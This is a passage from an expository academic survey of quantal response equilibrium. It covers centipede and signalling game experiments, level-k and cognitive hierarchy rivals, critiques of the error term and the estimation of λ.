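The differences in the first row are not statistically significant. On the grid, most sequences of moves end in a forfeit, so a strong pull towards uniform play also pulls the network towards forfeiting. By the time annealing has weakened this pull enough for the network to avoid forfeiting in rock-paper-scissors, the pull is too weak to keep the network mixing, and it settles near a single action. A moving reference stops favouring forfeits once the network has learned to avoid them. Maidment and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the underlying games are small. R-NaD also has a moving reference but did not beat plain entropy bonuses in the larger games of Rudolph and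 colleagues, so the benefit of a moving reference seems to depend on how it moves and on how many bad actions the game contains.

### More players and other payoffs

Perolat and colleagues' convergence proofs extend beyond two-player zero-sum games to what they call monotone games, which include many-player games made up of separate zero-sum contests between pairs of players. With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs alone are not enough for these proofs to apply. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a bystander who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs, so three-player zero-sum games have all the difficulties of general games.

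In the coordination game with payoffs of 3 and 2, regularised learning at λ = 3 with small steps can reach two different outcomes, depending on where the players start. If both start by choosing A with probability 0.4, they end up almost always choosing A, but if they start at 0.3, they end up almost always choosing B. Enough noise would make the solution unique, but it would also make the players noticeably imprecise. Annealing from a high temperature roughly follows the principal branch, except where the branch turns back.

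Computing an equilibrium is less useful outside two-player zero-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in a stag hunt, where a player who hunts the stag, as the better equilibrium prescribes, gets nothing if the other player hunts hares.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) abandon Nash equilibrium as the target in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They point out that in general games a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can make the computed Nash equilibrium jump to a completely different one, and a learning program always has such errors. Their solution concept combines noisy choice with risk aversion. With enough of both, it has a unique solution that varies smoothly with the payoffs.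 Noise alone would not guarantee this at the precisions of interest. Removing the noise and the risk aversion leads back to Nash equilibrium and its sensitivity to payoff errors.

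## Tests against human play in sequential games

Experimenters treat λ as a property of people and estimate it from their mistakes, whereas in a learning program it is a setting that keeps the updates stable. Much of the evidence on agent QRE (AQRE) comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger pile of money or pass.

### Why passing pays in the centipede game

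McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992) studied a four-move and a six-move version of the game. In the four-move version, a player who takes at move 1, 2, 3 or 4 gets $0.40, $0.80, $1.60 or $3.20, and the other player gets a quarter as much. If nobody takes, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60. In the six-move version, the payoffs keep doubling, so a player who takes at move 5 or 6 gets $6.40 or $12.80. If nobody takes, player 1 gets $25.60 and player 2 gets $6.40.

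By backward induction, player 2 should take at the last move, so player 1 should take just before that, and so on back to the first move, where the game should end with a total of $0.50 for the two players. In the laboratory, only 7% of the 281 four-move games ended at the first move. Among players who reached the later moves, the take rates were 0.38, 0.64 and 0.75. In the six-move game, the take rates from the first move to the last were 0.007, 0.065, 0.21, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.85. Of the 57 second players who reached the last move of the four-move game, 14 passed, even though passing was certain to cost each of them $1.60.

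AQRE starts from these late errors and works backwards. The logit version fits the four-move data best at λ = 1.70, with payoffs in dollars:

1. At move 4, taking pays player 2 $1.60 more than passing, so player 2 takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = 0.938.
2. At move 3, passing gives player 1 an expected 0.938 × 0.80 + 0.062 × 6.40 = $1.15. Taking gives $1.60, so player 1 takes with probability 0.68.
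3. At move 2, passing gives player 2 an expected $1.25, because player 1 will pass about a third of the time and player 2 can then usually collect $3.20. Taking gives only $0.80, so player 2 takes with probability 0.32.
4. At move 1, passing is worth $1.06 to player 1 and taking is worth $0.40. Player 1 takes with probability 0.25.

Passing is the better choice at moves 1 and 2. A 6% error rate at the last move raises the value of passing at move 3 from $0.80 to $1.15. Taking is still worth more, but the gap is small enough that player 1 passes fairly often at move 3, so player 2 gains by passing at move 2.

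### Which noise fits best

In 1999 Klaus Zauner fitted a probit version of the model, and Goeree and colleagues used the Luce power rule, which raises payoffs to the power λ. In a 2015 erratum to their 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey corrected the take rates for a further model, which combines logit noise with a small share of altruists who always pass. The table compares the four models with the data. The misfit rows give the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what the subjects did.

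| Move | Observed | Logit | Zauner's probit | Luce power rule | Logit with altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move game: 1 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Misfit | | 424.9 | 418.3 | about 426 | 402.5 |
| Six-move game: 1 | 0.007 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
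| 3 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Misfit | | 534.0 | 506.4 | about 495 | 454.4 |

All four models do much better than coin tossing, which has a misfit of 527 in the short game and 797 in the long one. They also capture the main pattern, that people take more often as the end approaches. But the logit model predicts too much taking at the first move and too little passing at the last. It predicts that about 66 of the 281 six-move games would end at the first move, but only two did.

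The logit and Luce rules mispredict the effect of stakes in opposite directions. The last four moves of the six-move game are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four. The Luce rule depends only on payoff ratios, so it predicts the same take rates in both, but subjects took more often at each of these four moves when the stakes were higher. Goeree and colleagues also cite an experiment with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, in which take rates were higher still but usually well short of 1 at the first move.

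Logit responds to stakes, but too strongly. With a fixed λ, quadrupling the payoffs has the same effect as quadrupling λ from 1.70 to 6.8. Fitting the six-move data instead gives λ = 0.61, which is equivalent to 2.44 in the smaller game. The Luce rule, with a single λ of 1.16 for both games, therefore has a lower total misfit than logit with a separate λ for each. It fits poorly at the second-to-last move, where it predicts a taking rate of 0.37 and the observed rates are 0.64 and 0.73.

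### Altruists

McKelvey and Palfrey's original explanation of the data, in 1992, relied on beliefs about altruism rather than payoff-dependent errors. They argued that if subjects think there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist, even selfish players have a reason to pass early on, because an altruist will pass again and leave them a larger pile. In equilibrium, the selfish players randomise in the early rounds and take more often as the pile grows.

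*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* concluded that AQRE can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. AQRE does account for the general pattern, but going by the figures in the erratum, adding altruists to the model still seems to improve the fit. Including 4% altruists in the short game and 3% in the long one reduces the misfit by 22 and 80 respectively, with one extra parameter in each game. Subjects played repeatedly, so the games are not independent and these reductions overstate the statistical confidence, but the second reduction is very large.

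The fitted λ also roughly doubles when altruists are included, to 3.31 and 1.33. Some of the passing that the simpler model treats as noise is therefore better explained by a few people who pass consistently. The altruists' share of the remaining players grows during play because selfish players drop out by taking. In the four-move model, altruists are 4% of second players at the start and about 6% of those who reach the last move.

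Altruism of this kind can't fully explain passing either. Later experimenters ran centipede games in which the total amount stays constant, so passing can't make both players better off. Subjects still often passed on the first move.

### How far the data are from the limit

The centipede game has a unique logit AQRE at each λ, and these equilibria converge to taking at every move as λ increases. The experimental data are far from that limit. At λ = 1.70, the value fitted to the four-move game, the probability of taking at move 1 is still falling as λ rises. It reaches a minimum of about 0.235 near λ = 2.2, returns to one half at about λ = 5 and passes 0.95 at about λ = 15.

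A good fit at λ = 1.70 is therefore very weak evidence about what people would do if they became much more precise. The observed rate of 0.07 is also well below the minimum the model predicts, so no value of λ can reproduce first-move behaviour in this game.

The centipede game also cannot test the logit branch as a way to choose between equilibria, because player 1 takes at the first move in every Nash equilibrium. Such a test requires a game whose equilibria lead to different outcomes.

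### Signalling games

In a signalling game, a sender who knows their own type sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses a reply. These games often have several sequential equilibria, supported by different beliefs about which type would send a message that no type sends in equilibrium. For *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) designed six games with two equilibria each. In each game, one equilibrium passes a stricter test than the other.

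In one of the games, the sender is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. The sender chooses among three messages, and the receiver chooses among three replies. The table shows the payoffs for the two messages that matter, with the sender's payoff first.

| | m₁, reply a₁ | m₁, reply a₂ | m₁, reply a₃ | m₂, reply a₁ | m₂, reply a₂ | m₂, reply a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
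| Type 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |

In one sequential equilibrium, both types send m₂ and the receiver replies a₃. The receiver would answer m₁ with a₁, which deters both types from sending it. That answer is optimal if the receiver believes a sender of m₁ is type 1 with probability at least 2/3.

The *intuitive criterion*, proposed by Cho and Kreps in 1987, rules out this belief. Type 1 gets 3 in equilibrium and at most 2 from m₁, whereas type 2 gets 2 in equilibrium and could get 3 from m₁. Only type 2 can gain from m₁, so the receiver should attribute it to type 2 and reply a₂. Type 2 would then switch to m₁, so the original equilibrium fails. In the equilibrium that satisfies the criterion, both types send m₁ and the receiver replies a₂.

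Logit noise leads to the same conclusion in this game. If nearly everyone sends m₂, switching to m₁ lowers type 1's payoff by two units more than type 2's, whatever mixture of a₁ and a₂ the receiver uses. Type 2 is therefore about exp(2λ) times as likely to switch, so as λ grows, the receiver's belief in type 2 after seeing m₁ approaches 1.

The intuitive criterion and logit equilibrium can disagree because the criterion depends on what a type could gain from the best plausible reply, while logit errors depend on what the type loses given the reply it expects. For example, suppose a sender of either type gets 2 by staying silent. If the sender speaks, the receiver replies Yes or No. The receiver gets 1 for saying Yes to type 2 or No to type 1, and 0 otherwise. Type 1 gets 1.9 from Yes and 1.5 from No, while type 2 gets 3 from Yes and 0 from No.

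In one equilibrium, both types stay silent because the receiver would say No. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium, since type 2 can gain by speaking and type 1 never can, but the logit branch leads to it. If the receiver says Yes or No with equal probability, speaking lowers type 1's expected payoff by 0.3 and type 2's by 0.5, so type 1 speaks more often. The receiver then says No more often than Yes, which reduces the payoff from speaking much more for type 2 than for type 1. By λ = 2, type 1 speaks with probability 0.30 and type 2 with probability 0.06, and the receiver says Yes with probability 0.21.

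If No gives type 2 a higher payoff of 1.2, silence is still an equilibrium, and the intuitive criterion still rejects it. But against a receiver who chooses Yes and No with equal probability, type 2 now expects 2.1 from speaking, which is more than silence gives, and the branch leads to the other equilibrium, in which type 2 speaks and the receiver says Yes.

In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) found that changing payoffs altered how play developed over time, even when the set of equilibria stayed the same. For some payoffs, the less refined equilibrium became more frequent, both in games where only one equilibrium was sequential and in games where both were sequential but only one passed the intuitive criterion. Banks and colleagues had found that subjects followed stricter criteria up to a point slightly beyond the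 intuitive criterion, after which the pattern broke down. They concluded that outcomes were specific to each game.

In 1998, McKelvey and Palfrey compared the logit selection with the data from both sets of experiments and reported that it predicted the patterns of behaviour, including where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion. This is better evidence for the logit branch than anything from the centipede game, because the selected equilibrium doesn't depend on a fitted λ. However, the experiments were already complete before the comparison, and the result does not show that people follow the branch. In the example with speaking and silence, a sender who assumes that the receiver tosses a coin makes the same initial choice as one on the branch, without needing correct beliefs about anyone's errors.

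### Players who think others are less sophisticated

In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 make no errors in responding to their beliefs, but their beliefs about other players are wrong.

In the four-move centipede game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to take or pass with equal probability. Player 1 therefore never takes, because passing at move 3 has an expected payoff of $3.60. A level-1 player 2 waits until move 4 to take. A level-2 player 1 foresees this and takes at move 3, so a level-3 player 2 takes at move 2. Player 1 takes at the first move only from level 4 upwards. A population of mostly low-level players thus produces take rates that rise towards the end, as AQRE does. Passing at the last move is harder to explain, because only level-0 players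 do it.

*Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends cognitive hierarchy theory to game trees. The resulting model, the dynamic cognitive hierarchy (DCH), is one of the main rivals to QRE, which Palfrey also co-developed. In DCH, a level-k player initially believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions, and updates this belief by Bayes' rule as the game goes on. Applications usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the model has one parameter, like logit AQRE.

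*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the models in an experiment with 192 subjects at two Californian universities. Everyone played six different six-move centipede games in three versions. In the direct version, subjects moved in turn. In the reduced version, they chose in advance the move at which they would take, if any. In the full version, they chose in advance what to do at every one of their moves, including those that their own earlier choices ruled out. The third model is a hybrid that keeps DCH's beliefs but replaces best responses with logit responses. The table gives the misfit, again as the negative log-likelihood.

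| Version | AQRE | DCH | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 975 | 1,009 | 920 |
| Reduced | 1,194 | 1,311 | 1,166 |
| Full | 1,789 | 1,939 | 1,786 |
| All data, one set of parameters | 3,986 | 4,270 | 3,927 |

AQRE and DCH have one parameter each, and AQRE fits better in every version. The hybrid, which has two parameters, fits best overall, and its advantage over AQRE is statistically significant except in the full version. That advantage is largest in the direct version, where subjects play the tree as drawn. So payoff-dependent noise seems necessary, but the assumption that everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's noise has less support.

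Adding noise to DCH raises the estimate of τ from 1.25 to about 4.0, which lowers the implied share of level-0 players, who choose at random, from about 29% to about 2%. The share is higher in plain DCH because only the random players can account for choices that no best response explains.

DCH did correctly predict one result before the experiment, that games would end later in the reduced version than in the direct one. Level-0 players choose evenly among their available options, so they take at the first move half the time in the direct version but only a quarter of the time in the reduced one, where they have four plans. Higher-level players respond by taking later too. On average, games ended at move 4.00 in the reduced version and 3.86 in the other two, a small but significant difference.

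However, the predicted sizes of the effect were wrong. Hu and colleagues had used a pilot with 16 subjects to pick three games in which the effect should be large and three in which it should be small. The effect was no larger in the first three games than in the other three. When they refitted the pilot data with the hybrid model, its predictions matched the pattern across games, but they did this after seeing the main experiment's results.

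### Learning along a different path

One defence of the logit selection interprets rising λ as growing experience, so that learners move along the branch. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2014), in *On the beliefs off the path*, tested this in an extensive-form game with several perfect equilibria but only one limiting logit equilibrium. Level-k reasoning converges to the same equilibrium as k goes to infinity, but along a different path, so it is possible to see which path people take.

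Breitmoser and colleagues fitted statistical models in which subjects can switch between rules for forming beliefs, some from the QRE path and some from level-k. Subjects followed the level-k path, moving gradually from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium, but they went back to level 1 after seeing opponents deviate from equilibrium. Because of these returns, the estimated process never fully settles. In the long run, 2.9% of behaviour is at level 0, 16.6% at level 1, 37.9% at level 2 and 42.6% at equilibrium.

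These results support the selected equilibrium more than the quantal response account of how people reach it. Level-k selects the same equilibrium, so it shares that support. In a game where the two models' limits differed, these results would be a reason to expect level-k to predict play better.

### Mistakes cluster in the same people

Standard AQRE gives everyone the same λ and makes errors at different information sets independent, so a player who has just made an unlikely mistake is no more likely than anyone else to make another. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, tested this prediction with decisions so simple that mistakes are unambiguous. Participants chose between two sums of money for themselves. In a second part, they chose between two such pairs and then picked a sum from the chosen pair. There were no opponents, so fairness and guesses about other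 people played no role.

Participants mistakenly chose the smaller sum 2.37% of the time in the one-step problems and the pair with the lower maximum 5.73% of the time in the two-step ones. Both kinds of mistake were less common when they reduced the payoff more, as a logit rule requires. But the mistakes were not independent. After a wrong first choice, a wrong second choice was more than 10 percentage points more likely. The same people made mistakes throughout, much like the altruists who keep passing in the centipede game. Letting λ vary between people can produce this pattern, but then a rational observer has to learn about a player's λ from each move.

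A separate group of participants predicted these choices and was paid for accuracy. They expected more mistakes than there were and overestimated how much cost mattered. They also inferred too little from a wrong first choice, using only about one ninth of the information it carried. More than one in eight said that a wrong first choice would never happen, and when asked what someone would do after making one, they still expected hardly any further mistakes.

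## Objections to the error term

All the QRE fits to the centipede and signalling data rely on an error term that the analyst adds to the players' payoffs. Critics object that the model can match any data if the errors are chosen suitably, and that λ, which sets the size of the errors, means something different in every game. They also find it implausible that people who cannot reliably pick the better of two actions know exactly how often everyone errs.

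### Shocks that explain anything

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE places no restriction on behaviour in a simultaneous-move game if the analyst can freely choose the distribution of the payoff shocks. For any frequencies of play in which every action has positive probability, there are shocks with mean zero that make those frequencies a QRE. Applied work normally assumes that the shocks to a player's different actions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The theorem holds if either part of this assumption is dropped, so that the shocks are independent with different distributions or correlated with the same distribution.

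In a prisoner's dilemma, a QRE can have players cooperate 90% of the time even though cooperation is strictly dominated. Suppose each player gets 25 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 46 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If 90% of players cooperate, cooperating yields 22.5 on average and defecting yields 41.5, a gap of 19. Now let cooperation have a mean-zero shock of +20 with probability 0.9 and −180 with probability 0.1, and let defection have no shock. The +20 shock exceeds the gap, so players cooperate whenever they receive it, which is 90% of the time. This matches the assumed rate of cooperation, so the profile is a QRE.

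Correlated shocks can do the same. Suppose the shock to defection is uniform between −100 and 100, and the shock to cooperation is 20 higher, minus 200 whenever this would take it above 100. Both shocks are then uniform over the same range. The shock to cooperation is 20 higher than the shock to defection with probability 0.9 and 180 lower with probability 0.1, so players again cooperate 90% of the time.

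With more actions, the analyst can choose the shocks one action at a time. Suppose the target frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first action gets a positive shock with probability 0.5, and the second gets one with probability 0.6. The second action's shocks, positive or negative, are large compared with the payoff gaps, and the first action's are much larger still. The player takes the first action if its shock is positive. Otherwise, the player takes the second action if its shock is positive (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3) and the third if it is not (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Haile and colleagues use two-point shocks like these only for simplicity, and mixtures of narrow normal distributions give exactly the same frequencies.

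The construction also works for agent QRE. When every action has positive probability, the observed frequencies determine the expected payoffs at every information set, and the analyst can choose shocks for each agent separately.

### What better-than-worse rules out

Goeree and colleagues call this critique irrelevant because virtually every application assumes i.i.d. shocks. Such shocks favour no action, so the action with the higher expected payoff must be chosen with higher probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, any cooperation rate above one half would therefore refute the model.

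*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, which responded to an early draft of the critique, puts the restrictions directly on the response function instead of on the shocks. Let σᵢⱼ(u) be the probability that player i chooses action j when the actions have expected payoffs u. A regular QRE is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy four axioms:

- Interiority: σᵢⱼ(u) > 0 for every action.
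- Continuity: σᵢⱼ is a continuous and differentiable function of u.
- Responsiveness: σᵢⱼ rises when uᵢⱼ rises and the other payoffs stay the same.
- Monotonicity: if uᵢⱼ > uᵢₖ, then σᵢⱼ > σᵢₖ.

Monotonicity alone rules out many strategy profiles. A player with K actions can rank them by probability in K! ways, and each ranking takes up the same share of the player's possible mixed strategies. Given the others' play, monotonicity allows only the ranking that matches the order of expected payoffs, unless some actions tie. So as long as no two actions always give the same payoff, regular QRE allows at most 1/K! of all profiles, which is a half with two actions, a sixth with three and 1/120 with five. The bound is exact when two players try to match each other's action. Other games allow a smaller share. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players must defect more than half the time, which leaves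 a quarter of the profiles.

In Ochs's matching-pennies game, the Nash equilibrium probabilities are 0.5 for Up and 0.2 for Left. Up is the row player's better action when the probability of Left is above 0.2, and Left is the column player's better action when the probability of Up is below 0.5. QRE is therefore consistent only with profiles where Up is between 0.5 and 1 and Left is between 0.2 and 0.5, which make up 15% of the possible profiles. Bland and Turocy list the observed frequencies of (Up, Left) in four blocks of periods. The first three blocks, (0.53, 0.37), (0.57, 0.39) and (0.61, 0.30), are inside this region. The last block covers only four periods and is just outside it, at (0.46, 0.29). The data could have contradicted QRE and mostly did not, although the three successes are less impressive than they would be in a game with more actions.

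A good fit is therefore stronger evidence for QRE in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-by-three game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper in which each player has one action that is unattractive at all but very low λ. As λ varies, the logit model can reproduce almost any split between the other two actions, as long as the better one is played at least as often. If subjects avoid the unattractive action, as many theories would predict, the logit model fits almost automatically. Haile and colleagues suggest computing the whole range of possible QREs before interpreting a fit. Fitting better than Nash equilibrium is also not enough to support QRE, because Nash is the special case in which the shocks vanish.

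The i.i.d. assumption is also open to doubt. Larger payoffs might come with larger shocks, for example, if people find large sums harder to evaluate. But an analyst can test QRE without this assumption by comparing behaviour across games, as long as the shocks do not change between games. One of Haile and colleagues' tests particularly suits sequential games. Suppose player 1 chooses among three actions, and player 2 sees the choice and replies. If the experimenter removes one of player 1's actions, player 2's replies to the other two should stay the same, and so should player 1's expected payoffs from those two actions.

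Suppose that player 1 chooses action 3 in 70% of games when the only alternative is action 1, and also in 70% when the only alternative is action 2. The shocks must then make action 3 better than action 1 in 70% of cases and better than action 2 in 70%, so action 3 must be better than both in at least 40%. If player 1 chooses action 3 only 30% of the time when all three are available, no joint distribution of shocks can explain the data. Haile and colleagues prove that the first mover's behaviour is consistent with QRE if and only if it satisfies a full set of such inequalities, the Block–Marschak conditions from the theory of individual choice.

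Other authors have tightened or extended the tests that assume no formula for the noise. The symmetry conditions that Friedman and Mauersberger used for equilibrium selection also cut the set of regular QREs by more than half in their examples. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2023) develops tests for two-action games in which players' private types vary continuously.

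The theorem thus rules out counting a good fit to a single game as support for QRE when the shocks were chosen to produce that fit. It is a much weaker objection to logit QRE with the same λ across several games. However, Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new λ for each treatment, which removes the restriction across games.

### What λ measures

Because λ is measured in inverse payoff units, an estimate twice as high in one experiment as in another may mean only that the payoffs were half as large. Converting both to the same currency removes that difference, but only if λ is a stable property of people. The evidence for that stability is mixed. According to Haile and colleagues, one λ could explain how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people submit claims and the lower claim earns a bonus. But a single noise distribution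 failed a formal test in an auction experiment and predicted poorly across a wider collection of games.

The estimate of λ also depends on the method. The equilibrium-correspondence method follows the branch of logit QREs and picks the point that makes the data most likely. The empirical-payoff method calculates what each action would have earned against the opponents' observed frequencies of play, treats those payoffs as fixed, and fits λ as if each player faced a one-person decision, so it doesn't require computing an equilibrium. If the data come from a logit QRE, the two estimates converge to the same value as the sample grows.

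Bland and Turocy tested both methods in samples of realistic size. They simulated a two-bidder sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder had one of six private values: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11 in the low-values version, and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12 in the high-values version. Bids were whole numbers from 0 to 6. For each true λ, they drew 200 samples from the agent QRE, each with 40 bids per value. The table gives the median estimates.

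| True λ | Low values, empirical payoffs | Low values, equilibrium correspondence | High values, empirical payoffs | High values, equilibrium correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |

At λ = 16 with low values, the empirical-payoff estimate was the lower of the two in 99.5% of samples. Sampling error is a likely cause, since very precise bidders respond to payoff differences so small that they can be hidden or reversed in a sample of 40 observations per value. The bias is smaller with high values, so a researcher using this method could conclude that bidders were less careful in the low-values treatment even if their λ was the same in both. In some other games, the method overestimates λ.

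For the last four periods of Ochs's game, the equilibrium-correspondence method gives λ = ∞ (perfect precision), while the empirical-payoff method gives λ = 0 (no precision). The first estimate is infinite because the observed frequencies, (0.46, 0.29), are close to the Nash equilibrium that the branch approaches as λ grows. But Up and Left were each slightly the better action against those frequencies, and the players chose each less than half the time. Any positive λ would make the better actions more likely than the worse ones, so the empirical-payoff method fits best with uniform play, which is λ = 0.

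Bland and Turocy's results support using the equilibrium-correspondence method where it is feasible, and they recommend considering the fitted choice probabilities separately from λ. This is sensible because the probabilities have the same meaning in every game. λ is then little more than a label for a point on the branch, although many papers interpret it as rationality or experience. The objection does not affect the limiting logit equilibrium in the same way, because multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number changes the λ attached to each point on the branch but not where the branch ends.

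### Careless players with perfect knowledge

In the four-move centipede game, QRE players seem oddly error-prone for people who can predict errors so well. At the fitted λ of 1.70, player 1 passes at move 3 with probability 0.32, although taking would pay $0.45 more. Yet at move 1, the same player correctly allows for player 2's error rates at moves 2 and 4, and for their own error rate at move 3. Someone who can do that calculation should also be able to see that taking is better at move 3.

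Playing the QRE earns player 1 about $0.90 on average. A player who knew everyone's error rates could earn about $1.16 against the same opponent by always passing at move 1 and always taking at move 3. The Nash strategy of taking at once earns $0.40, so neither equilibrium is good advice for a rational player facing this opponent. Player 1 can use the QRE to forecast player 2's mistakes, but a player who acts on that forecast is no longer playing the QRE. If both players acted on it, and each knew that the other would, they would play the Nash equilibrium.

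Defenders can answer that QRE players do maximise, but that their payoffs include private shocks. According to Haile and colleagues, this requires that the shocks be independent across players, that everyone know the basic payoffs and the distribution of the shocks, and that each player alone know the values of their own shocks. Nobody can then gain by deviating, and the advice to each player is to choose whatever is best given their own shocks.

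Interpreting the errors as private information about payoffs removes the irrationality, but the shocks must then be plausible as tastes. At λ = 1.70 each shock has a standard deviation of about $0.75, and a second player who passes at the last move must prefer passing by more than the $1.60 it costs. Some altruists may well have such a preference, but altruists pass consistently, whereas the standard model draws new shocks at every move. In agent QRE, a player who moves twice also ignores the benefit of being able to act on their own later tastes. The private-information interpretation therefore makes each agent rational, but it makes the whole player rational only if that player moves once.

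The defender's choice of QRE definition also matters. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) connects the shock version to random utility, in which people maximise payoffs that vary from person to person, and regular QRE to imperfect choice with a fixed payoff function. I.i.d. shocks satisfy both definitions. But a defender who uses only the regularity axioms to answer the objection that QRE can fit any data has not shown that anyone maximises payoffs.

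### How much the players need to know

Even maximising players need correct beliefs about how others will act. Liu and Maccheroni asked whether players could reach such beliefs by reasoning alone. They assumed that players are rational, that everyone believes this of everyone else (and believes that others believe it, and so on), and that the distribution of the shocks is common knowledge. They did not assume that anyone knows how the others will play.

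In one of their examples, two players choose heads or tails. One wins 1 if the sides match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. Each action's shock is uniform between −2 and 2. A player whose shock for heads is at least 1 higher than for tails will choose heads whatever the opponent does. This happens with probability 9/32, and the same is true of tails, so each player can deduce that the opponent will choose each side with probability at least 9/32, or 0.28. This rules out the most extreme beliefs, so a smaller difference between the shocks is enough to settle a player's choice. Repeating the reasoning raises the lower bound to 0.40, then 0.45, then 0.48, and it converges to 1/2, which is the only QRE. The players need to know how the shocks are distributed, but they can deduce each other's behaviour.

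The argument fails when the noise is small compared with the payoffs. In an asymmetric version, one player wins 9 instead of 1 when both choose heads, and the shocks follow an extreme value distribution with λ = 5. The lower bounds stay extremely close to zero, so reasoning rules out almost nothing, even though the QRE is unique. Liu and Maccheroni prove that every QRE is consistent with their assumptions, but that in general so are many other patterns of play. In such games, QRE must also assume, as Nash equilibrium does, that players' beliefs about others' behaviour happen to be correct. This makes the objection about excessive knowledge less specific to QRE but does not answer it. Liu and Maccheroni consider only games in which each player moves once, so their analysis does not address players' knowledge of their own later mistakes.

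Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, allow players to differ in λ. In one version of their model, everyone knows the true distribution of λ. In the other, truncated QRE, players systematically underestimate how precisely others respond to payoffs, so their beliefs are incorrect. The centipede experiments also suggest dropping the assumption of correct beliefs. Cognitive hierarchy theory is a special case of truncated QRE.

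Differences in λ between players also change how the average error rate responds to stakes. Suppose half the players have λ = 0.5 and the other half have λ = 5. When the better of two actions pays 1 more, 19% of choices are wrong. When it pays 4 more, 6% are wrong, and the players with λ = 0.5 make nearly all of these errors. A single λ that gives 19% at the lower stakes would predict only 0.3% at the higher stakes. In the centipede game, the error rate at the last move fell from 25% to 15% when the stakes quadrupled, so a mixed population seems to fit better than a single λ. Friedman and Mauersberger point out that in a one-move game, such a population behaves like one representative player with an averaged response function. In a game tree, the average response function of those still playing changes as the game goes on.

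*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) drops both λ and the requirement that beliefs be correct. An M equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities together with a set of beliefs. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs, even if wrong, must rank the actions in the same order as correct beliefs would. Together, the choice sets contain the same behaviour as regular QRE.

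In Ochs's game, this means that Up has a probability between 0.5 and 1, and Left between 0.2 and 0.5, as before. But the row player may believe that Left has any probability above 0.2, even 0.9, because Up is the better action for all such beliefs. The column player need only believe that Up is more likely than Down, and nobody has to know an error distribution.

M equilibrium gives up precision. *S Equilibrium* (2023), which proposes an alternative, objects that M equilibrium's sets of choices can be unrealistically large even in simple games. It also argues that M equilibrium still requires beliefs to be too accurate when there are many actions, because players must rank all the inferior actions correctly as well as identify the best one.

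### Accuracy limited by unstable learning

Interpreting λ as experience would explain how players can have accurate beliefs but still make mistakes. They can observe how often others choose each action without solving any equations. But players with enough experience to know those frequencies exactly should also know the payoffs exactly, and should stop making mistakes.

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) proposes that learning can prevent further learning. Players can improve their payoff estimates only while their opponents' behaviour is stable. But greater precision makes them react more sharply to one another, and in some games play then starts to cycle. Old observations become misleading, so precision cannot rise further.

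The model starts from λ = 0 and uniform play. At each λ, players repeatedly make logit responses to one another's latest choice probabilities. λ rises in small steps until these responses no longer settle down to a QRE. The model predicts the last stable QRE, so the analyst does not have to estimate λ. If the responses settle down at every λ, play reaches a Nash equilibrium.

In Ochs's game the rule stops at λ ≈ 2.46, where the QRE probabilities of Up and Left are about 0.62 and 0.34. Over all 52 periods, subjects chose Up about 56% of the time and Left about 35%. The QRE prediction is fairly good for a model with no fitted parameter. It is much closer than the Nash equilibrium for Left, but not for Up.

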